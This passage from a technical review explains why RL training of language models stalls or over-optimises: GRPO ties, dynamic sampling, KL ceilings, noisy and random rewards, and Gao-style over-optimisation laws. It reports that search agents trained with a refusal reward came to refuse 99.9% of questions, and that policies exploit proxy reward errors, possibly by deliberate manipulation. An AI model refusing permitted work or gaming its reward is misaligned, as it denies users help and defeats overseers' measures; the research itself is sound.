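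A further test used four public reward models on several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model raised the gold reward most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, produced the highest reward variance and the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy. It did not produce the largest gain in gold reward, so high variance does not help if the reward model scores worse responses higher.

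Scaling up all the rewards raises their variance but does not fix stagnation. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and scaling amplifies the noise in that estimate along with the signal. Scaling did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. The researchers suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between preferred and rejected responses, but how best to raise variance remains an open question.

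### Groups in which every response scores alike

Unlike Adam, GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, so rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This restores the size of the update but adds no information. If the reward model's errors are larger than a thousandth of a point, the update mostly reflects those errors.

Even the rescaling fails when all the rewards in a group are equal, because each reward then equals the group mean and each advantage is zero divided by zero. Implementations set these advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the GRPO objective then has zero gradient and that any KL penalty remains. Such a group can therefore pull the policy back towards the reference model without helping to increase the reward.

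Identical rewards are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is all right or all wrong with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this formula for the share of groups without a gradient. One could also keep sampling a problem until both a right and a wrong answer appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average.

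| Success rate | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Groups of 16 with identical rewards | Average samples until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 10 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 100 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 1,000 |

The same rates apply to problems the policy nearly always solves, so the supply of useful prompts shrinks as training succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends logging from the first step the share of groups whose responses all get the same reward, because learning can stop while the other charts still look fine.

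### Dynamic sampling

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The method discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Without it, a batch of 512 prompts might contain only a few hundred that contribute to the gradient, and that number would keep falling, making each update noisier.

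Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on mathematics problems with 16 responses to each. Plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, a competition for secondary-school students. Four other changes raised the score to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50, the largest gain from any single change. Dynamic sampling meant generating more responses per step, but training converged sooner because it needed fewer steps. The experiment doesn't show what dynamic sampling would have added on its own, since its effect may depend on the other four changes.

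Later results for dynamic sampling are more mixed. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to judge image quality, found identical rewards in 3,282 of 20,832 GRPO groups, or 15.75%. Dynamic sampling removed all of these groups, but the correlations between the model's scores and the reference scores rose by less than 0.01. It also required generating 1.866 times as many responses and made each pass over the data take about 40% longer, so the developers went back to GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight responses, dynamic sampling required more computation without reliably improving task performance. The paper suggests that the filter can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones, but this does not fit DAPO's rule, which removes whole groups.

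A more serious objection is that the filter may discard prompts the policy should learn to solve. With 16 responses per prompt, a problem with a 1% success rate is dropped 85% of the time because all the responses fail. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size thus biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and varies the number of samples per prompt instead.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that, on hard problems, the filter also raises the average penalty for a wrong answer much more than the average reward for a right one. At a 1% success rate and 16 responses per problem, its argument implies that the filter makes the penalty about seven times larger and leaves the reward practically unchanged. The paper concludes that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled without strengthening the right ones. However, the advantages within every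 mixed group still add up to zero, so the filter does not make total penalties exceed total rewards in the group.

Other methods try to use hard prompts with less extra sampling. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once a correct response appears. If none does, it replaces one wrong response with a correct one from earlier in training, if one exists. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model on preferences about emotion, adds the correct answer to any all-wrong group. With eight wrong answers, the usual formula would give the correct one an advantage of 2.83 and each wrong one −0.35. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to pick prompts that will give mixed groups before generating any responses. Each of these methods depends on a known answer, a past success or a good forecast. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes finding a signal that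 stays informative under identical rewards and needs no outside computation as an open challenge.

### Keeping rewards apart in practice

Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so the spread of rewards depends on how a developer asks for judgements. When Reflection trained Beam to be helpful, a judge model compared each response with an anchor, a fixed response from another model to the same prompt. The judge chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and Reflection converted that level into a reward between 0 and 1.

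The choice of anchor determined the difficulty. When the anchors were too easy, the rewards were saturated at the start of training and barely distinguished good responses from better ones. Anchors from mid-sized models worked at first, but the rewards were saturated by the end. Reflection moved to stronger anchors and a stronger judge between its first and second recipes, and conversational quality improved. Because it changed both together, the improvement can't be credited to the anchors alone.

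The format of the judgement also affected the spread of rewards. Reflection tried pointwise scores, in which the judge rates each response by itself, and each group's scores fell within about a quarter of the reward range. If the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, the variance falls to a sixteenth. GRPO would undo a perfectly uniform compression, but it would also magnify any inconsistency in the judge's ratings. A fixed deduction, such as Reflection's penalty for long answers, also has four times the relative effect when scores span a quarter of the range.

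Rewards based on the judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its choice, had a different fault. They were close to the maximum even when the responses differed only marginally in quality, or not at all. The five-level comparisons worked better than either alternative. Reflection also kept the order of the two responses fixed for each prompt, so any bias towards the first position affected the whole group equally and cancelled out of the advantages.

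During training, Reflection's system discarded groups with saturated rewards. To lose fewer groups on factual questions, the company also filtered those questions beforehand. Beam received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Reflection scored 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions on which all 16 received the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by mean reward and drew equally from each to keep both hard and easy questions.

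*What Broke & Why* recommends a reward with finer gradations because it produces fewer ties. In Reflection's results on instruction-following, however, a reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise led to more fully correct responses than partial credit did. The prompts had about 22 requirements on average. Partial credit separates more responses, but it does so partly by rewarding progress that never leads to a complete answer.

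The starting policy also affected how fast the model improved, as the theory predicts. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its supervised examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The model's initial conversational score didn't change, but it rose much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe. Reflection calls the result surprising and gives no cause. A wider spread of rewards among the new model's responses would explain it, but so would other differences between the two starting models.

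## Stagnation from tight limits, noisy labels and missing responses

Training can also stall even when good responses clearly outscore bad ones. A tight limit on KL divergence may prevent the policy from changing enough to take advantage of the difference. The reward may be based on incorrect labels or too few of them. The policy may also never produce the response that should be rewarded.

### What a KL limit allows

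Take a prompt on which the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the policy may move at most K nats from the reference model, its mean reward can rise by at most

σ × √(2K)

Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. A divergence of half a nat allows a gain of one standard deviation, two nats allow two, and eight nats allow four.

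Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this ceiling, and it follows in a few steps from the RLHF objective. For any β, expected reward minus β × KL is at most β log Z, where Z is now the reference model's average of exp(reward / β). For Gaussian rewards, log Z equals μ/β + σ²/(2β²). Any policy within K nats of the reference model therefore satisfies

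mean reward − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This bound holds for every positive β and is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), where both terms equal σ√(K/2) and add up to σ√(2K). The optimal policy for this β reaches the ceiling exactly, because it moves the bell curve up by σ²/β = σ√(2K) without changing its width.

Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit. With 16 samples, its KL divergence is 1.84 nats, which allows a gain of at most 1.92 standard deviations. The best of 16 Gaussian draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Reinforcement learning usually gains less for the same divergence because many changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward.

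The ceiling can fail when rewards don't follow a bell curve. In the earlier example, the better response has a probability of 10% and scores one point more, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Raising its probability to 50% takes 0.51 nats and gains 0.4 points, or 1.33 standard deviations, which exceeds the formula's limit of 1.01. But half a nat can raise a rare behaviour from 1% to at most about 22% of responses, however high its reward.

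Aouad and colleagues apply the bound to the gold reward, the score that stands in for true quality. Even a developer who knew that score perfectly couldn't gain more within the same limit. The number of comparisons used to train the reward model sets a second ceiling, which may be lower.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers usually limit divergence with the penalty β rather than a fixed cap. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined whether the penalty also helps a policy improve more for the same divergence. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold reward and label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then used PPO to train GPT-3 policies against the smaller models.

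When Gao and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, measured by KL divergence. A KL penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which they compare to early stopping, but did not raise it at any given KL. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update on its own, so an explicit penalty may have less effect.

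Later evidence is mostly indirect. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with an idealised version of KL-penalised training, which they simulated by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt using the formula for the optimum. Under both methods, the highest gold reward grew with the number of comparisons along the same kind of curve. This fits the view that how a developer imposes the limit matters little, although they did not train a policy with either method. The two methods do differ when the labels contain errors.

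### Too few labels and wrong labels

A reward model needs a minimum amount of data to guide training. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gain in gold reward. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but using four times as much data helped substantially. More training steps therefore could not make up for the lack of data.

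The threshold may not apply to newer models. Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a single smooth curve closely fitted the resulting gains.

Label errors have a more predictable effect. Rad and colleagues describe a grader by J, the share of good responses it accepts minus the share of bad ones. If it accepts 80% of the good and 30% of the bad, J is 0.5. Good responses then receive on average half a point more reward than bad ones, instead of a full point, and training needs about twice as many steps. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about quality, and below zero training makes the policy worse. In experiments on Python tasks, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

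Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When the rewards were reversed on half the questions, it learned nothing.

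Some models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty. The penalty's effect follows from the formula for the optimum. At β = 0.2, a response that starts with a probability of 10% and scores one point more than the alternative ends at 94%. If errors halve the gap in scores, it ends at 58%, and further training can't raise it. With noisy labels, a penalty is therefore no longer equivalent to early stopping, because a run that stopped early could resume and keep improving.

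### Why random rewards can change a model

Accuracy can rise even at J = 0, where one would expect no progress. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding a match to a wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Coin-toss rewards mostly left the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models unchanged or lowered it.

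Much of the gain came from the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although it could not run any. Its accuracy was 60.9% on problems where it wrote code and 28.0% on the others. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of its solutions contained code. Simply starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points.

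A random reward can move a policy because its effect is zero only on average. In any one group, some responses get a positive advantage by chance, and the update makes them more likely. These random fluctuations correspond to genetic drift in evolution, and Rad and colleagues show that they shrink with the square root of the group size. Since the same weights produce every response, an update that happens to favour writing code on one prompt can also make code more common on other prompts.

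Drift makes the model change, but Shao and colleagues attribute the usual rise in accuracy to clipping. With a margin of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 60% to 72% in one batch before clipping stops its gradient, but from 1% it can rise only to 1.2%. Behaviors that are already common therefore have more room to increase. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose steadily, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

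Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) copied these settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens and mainly reduced policy entropy. The two experiments used the same model and settings, so their disagreement suggests that chance decides much of the outcome.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards harm accurate models less, because these models give fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model did improve from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. But in their formula, the expected damage equals the entire signal that a correct reward would provide, whatever the model's accuracy, so the average training signal is still zero. The formula explains why accurate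 models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how training on spurious rewards activates memorised answers.

Memorised answers cannot fully explain the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from after a little more training on more specialised data. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the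 later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier version 0.6. The quality of the responses can't explain the differences between the two versions, so they must come from the model being trained.

The researchers then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run with another OLMo-2 version rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random updates can apparently bring out a skill the model has but rarely uses, provided the prompt elicits it.

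Random rewards do not raise scores reliably. Across twelve versions of the model, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The largest gain was an average over eight runs, and four of them produced most of it. Because random rewards can raise scores at all, a rising score is weak evidence that a reward works. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control and testing more than one model family.

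### Responses that the policy never samples

Reward can reinforce a response only after it has been sampled. A useful response may never be sampled, even though a softmax gives every possible response some probability. If training draws 160 responses to a prompt in total, a response with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once.

One solution is to introduce the behaviour with supervised examples, as Reflection did to teach Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer. The examples had to match Beam's knowledge, so Reflection took them from an earlier version of Beam that had already trained on such questions. Reflection sampled that version 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. It took examples of declining only from questions that the earlier version had never answered correctly and had mostly declined, and examples of answering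 from questions on which that version had given no wrong answers and was mostly correct.

Reflection also kept the hardest questions for reinforcement learning only if at least one response to each was a refusal, because a group of wrong answers alone cannot teach a model to decline. Before this stage, Beam answered wrongly at high reasoning effort on 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort, compared with 12% afterwards. Reflection notes that the training taught Beam no new facts and reduced wrong answers without adding right ones.

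Models do not always need seeding to learn to decline. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents by reinforcement learning from scratch, with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing. The agents could already refuse when training began, and selection reinforced this far too much, so that they ended up refusing 99.9% of questions.

### The dispute over the base model's reach

If training can only amplify what it samples, it may never find solutions that the base model lacks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this view using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models often caught up when given many. The base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. The range of solvable problems often narrowed during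 reinforcement learning, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions could widen it.

Several results from 2026 fit this account. In *What Broke & Why*, training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small Qwen model failed before training and solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. The same paper also found that 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and it concludes that long training can modestly improve reasoning.

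Critics of the 2025 result argue that it describes ordinary training methods more than reinforcement learning itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that every sampled answer fails on problems at the edge of a model's ability, so standard training gets no signal from them. It argues that ordering or structuring the tasks in a curriculum can supply the missing signal and enable the model to solve problems it previously failed even with many attempts.

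Training on easier problems first can make a rare solution common enough to reinforce. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, and the model takes each one 1% of the time. The whole solution then appears once in 10,000 samples. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately until the model takes each one 50% of the time, the whole solution appears in a quarter of samples. The base model could already produce this solution, but training directly on the full problem would almost never have found it.

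Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of reach. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when few answers are possible, a model given enough samples will eventually guess the correct one by chance. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 uniform random guesses will include it 64% of the time. A model's current accuracy is also a poor guide to how much training can improve it. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both had 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic. After training with rewards for correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

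*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares the rival explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". Both sides can agree that training never gives probability to a response that had none. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much this limit matters in practice depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. Most of the evidence for a hard boundary comes from small models and short runs. Beam's developers generated more than 100 million responses over four weeks and saw no plateau, but they did not report whether the base model could have solved the same tasks with enough attempts.

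### Telling the causes apart in the logs

A flat reward curve looks the same whatever causes it. Other quantities that training code can record separate the causes better.

| Measurement | Tight KL limit | Noisy or scarce labels | Missing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model | Levels off | Often keeps rising | Rises little on the affected prompts |
| Rewards within a group | Still spread out | Still spread out | Mostly identical and low |
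| Quality on a trusted test | Levels off along with KL | Flat, or different in each run | Flat on the affected prompts |
| Change that should help | A lower β | More or cleaner labels | Demonstrations or easier tasks |

If a developer suspects that the KL limit is holding back the reward, they can divide the gain in mean reward by the reward's standard deviation under the reference model and compare the result with the ceiling, √(2K). If the two are close, the policy is already gaining nearly as much reward as the limit allows, and only a looser limit will bring much more. A gain far below the ceiling suggests that the policy is moving in directions that don't affect the reward. Since reinforcement learning normally falls short of the ceiling, an earlier successful run is a fairer comparison than the formula alone.

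To check for noise, people can regrade a few hundred responses, and the developer can calculate J from how well the new grades agree with the original labels. The developer can also compare training on random rewards with training on the real reward. If both produce the same gain, the labels have contributed nothing measurable. This comparison requires several runs with different random seeds, because a single run on random rewards can look like success.

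When a policy rarely produces a good response, many groups contain only failures. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model whose success rate had fallen to 2% after too much supervised fine-tuning. With eight responses per prompt, about 85% of its groups provided no gradient because every response failed and received the same score. A reward that can't distinguish between responses also produces identical scores, so someone has to read the responses to find the cause. If they differ in quality, the problem is the reward. If they are all bad, a few demonstrations of the desired behaviour should get the policy learning again, as long as the reward model scores those demonstrations higher than the policy's own responses.

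## How true quality rises and falls as pressure grows

When a policy does learn, its proxy reward usually rises throughout training. True quality, as people judge it, also rises at first, but it often levels off and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. Developers would like to predict how much quality a policy can gain before the fall begins, and how far from the reference model it will be by then.

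### A curve measured with human raters

OpenAI measured such a curve in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The researchers trained GPT-3 models to summarise Reddit posts, running PPO against a single reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. They varied the KL coefficient β so that some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far away. Paid labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

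Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as the reward rose. Policies trained against this reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the reference model, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. One policy in the comparison had moved 250 nats.

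Human ratings make such curves expensive. For *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for developing preference-training methods, the researchers paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. At that price, a curve with 20 points would cost nearly $5,000, and it would take many curves to learn how the peak depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of data.

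### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in 2022 by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 policies on InstructGPT's demonstrations. They then sampled pairs of responses and labelled 100,000 of them with the gold model, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

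The researchers then raised the proxy reward with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, and recorded the gold reward along the way. They switched off the KL penalty for PPO because it had not raised the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

Every proxy was smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason, which is that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and a gold model much larger than its proxies reproduces that mismatch.

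One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was a sponge, which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for individual prompts are jagged, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

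### Two fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The ceiling on reward at a given KL also grows with the square root. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α_bon − β_bon × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α_RL − β_RL × log d)

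In both formulas, the α term describes the gain from moving away from the reference model, and the β term describes how distance reduces that gain. β_bon and β_RL are fitted numbers, unrelated to the KL coefficient β.

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the gold reward is α_bon d − β_bon d², and its slope is α_bon − 2β_bon d. Setting this to zero gives

d = α_bon / (2β_bon)

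The gold reward at this point is α_bon² / (4β_bon). It returns to zero at twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α_RL − β_RL log d − β_RL, because the derivative of d log d is log d + 1. The slope is zero when log d = α_RL/β_RL − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gold reward of β_RL × d, where d is the distance at the peak. The gold reward returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

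The illustrative values α_bon = 0.8, β_bon = 0.2, α_RL = 0.5 and β_RL = 0.2 make the arithmetic easy and do not come from the experiment. With these values, best-of-n peaks at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold reward of 0.80. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 0.90.

| KL from the reference model | Samples that best-of-n needs | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
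|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 nats | 147 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 10 nats | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 16 nats | 24 million | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 nats | 1.3 billion | −0.42 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 50 nats | out of reach | – | 0.77 |
| 148 nats | out of reach | – | 0 |

With these coefficients, the best of 24 million responses according to the proxy is on average no better than a single random response.

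Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law accurately predicted the new gold rewards.

The evidence for the logarithm in the other law is weaker. The law's slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Gao and colleagues also looked for a formula for the proxy reward and found none that fitted well. The lack of one matters in practice because developers can always see the proxy reward, while fitting α and β requires gold scores.

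### How model size moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Under PPO, a single value of α_RL fitted all the proxies, while β_RL fell as they grew, so true quality peaked later and higher with a larger proxy.

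Because β_RL appears in an exponent, small reductions in it move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering β_RL from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 0.68 to 0.90. Because the trend is logarithmic, each further reduction of the same size requires adding more parameters. Going from 300 million to 3 billion parameters should lower β_RL by about as much as going from 3 million to 30 million.

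Policy size mattered less. The researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so there was no sign that the more capable policy found the proxy's flaws sooner. A comparison of only two sizes can't rule out a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

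### Equal KL is not equal pressure

Equal KL does not mean equal pressure for PPO and best-of-n. At 10 nats in the table, best-of-n is already well past its peak, while reinforcement learning is still improving. In the actual experiment too, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to start lowering it.

Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the reference model, and its KL divergence from that model grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

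Some of that divergence has no effect on the reward. If a response contains ten places where the reference model writes "do not" or "don't" with equal probability, and the policy learns to always write "don't", the divergence rises by 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2,800 samples to reach the same divergence, and all of it would come from choosing responses with higher rewards.

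Proxy reward is a better basis for comparison, because both methods raise it directly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO gained less gold reward for the same proxy reward at first, but it reached a higher peak. Human judgements support this comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries with the same average reward to be similar in quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the reference model.

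KL remains useful for comparing runs of the same method. If true quality under PPO peaks at 20 nats with one reward model, a developer can reasonably look for the peak near 20 nats when training a different policy with PPO against the same reward model. That figure would be a poor guide to where quality peaks under best-of-n.

### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

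They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three train on a margin m, the gap in implied reward between the winner and the loser. They differ in the loss:

- DPO uses −log σ(m), which keeps falling however large the margin gets.
- IPO uses (m − 1)², which is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises again beyond it.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches 1.

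The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. For each method and size, they used seven values of the KL coefficient β to vary how far the policies moved from the reference model. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts, and the researchers used the policy's win rate in place of a gold reward.

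Win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, as in Gao's experiment. Policies with large KL budgets often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, after about 23,000 pairs. Their win rates then fell while KL kept rising. A developer who trains for one full pass by default may therefore end up with a worse model than an earlier checkpoint.

DPO and SLiC behaved alike. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model and declined less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model and began to get worse almost immediately. In DPO one network serves as both policy and reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. This dependence on size is therefore compatible with Gao's experiment, in which policy size hardly mattered but a smaller reward model made quality peak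 earlier.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Gao's best-of-n law, which is quadratic in d (the square root of KL), fitted about as well. The results therefore support a peak in d but don't show which of the two laws is right for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some differences between neighbouring points. They saw similar humps for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

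The training statistics were little help in predicting a decline in quality. Within each model size, the share of pairs that a policy's implied reward ranked correctly had no discernible relationship with the win rate, and a falling loss was no better a predictor.

True quality declines differently in DPO than in PPO. A PPO policy samples unfamiliar responses, and the reward model may score them too highly. DPO's loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the dataset, as the earlier three-response example showed. To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem in which each response consists of three choices, each among three options. They trained a small network on a few demonstrations and a single preference pair. Under all three methods, the probability of both responses in the pair, including the preferred one, could fall substantially,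 and a few responses that were in neither the demonstrations nor the pair gained much of the lost probability.

Some of this movement may be necessary. In the summarisation runs, the win rate at first rose while the probability of the preferred summaries fell, and it declined only after that probability dropped past a certain point.

### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they showed that the achievable gain grows like

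√( min(log M, K) )

The argument starts with a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.

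At best, then, the policy can find the top response among about 2pM candidates. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Combined with the ceiling of σ√(2K) from the KL budget, this gives

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

The bound holds for noisy labels as well as perfect ones, and Aouad and colleagues showed how to come close to it. With M = 20,000 comparisons, one can compare every pair among 200 responses, which takes 19,900 comparisons and ranks all 200 if the labels are correct. In general, this method ranks about √(2M) responses rather than 2M. Because the formula uses a logarithm, ranking fewer responses reduces the gain by at most a factor of about √2 when both M and the dataset are large.

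The lower of the two limits, the KL budget K and log(pM), decides the outcome. If K is well below log(pM), the policy leaves some information in the comparisons unused. If K is well above it, further movement can't bring a real gain and may exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM).

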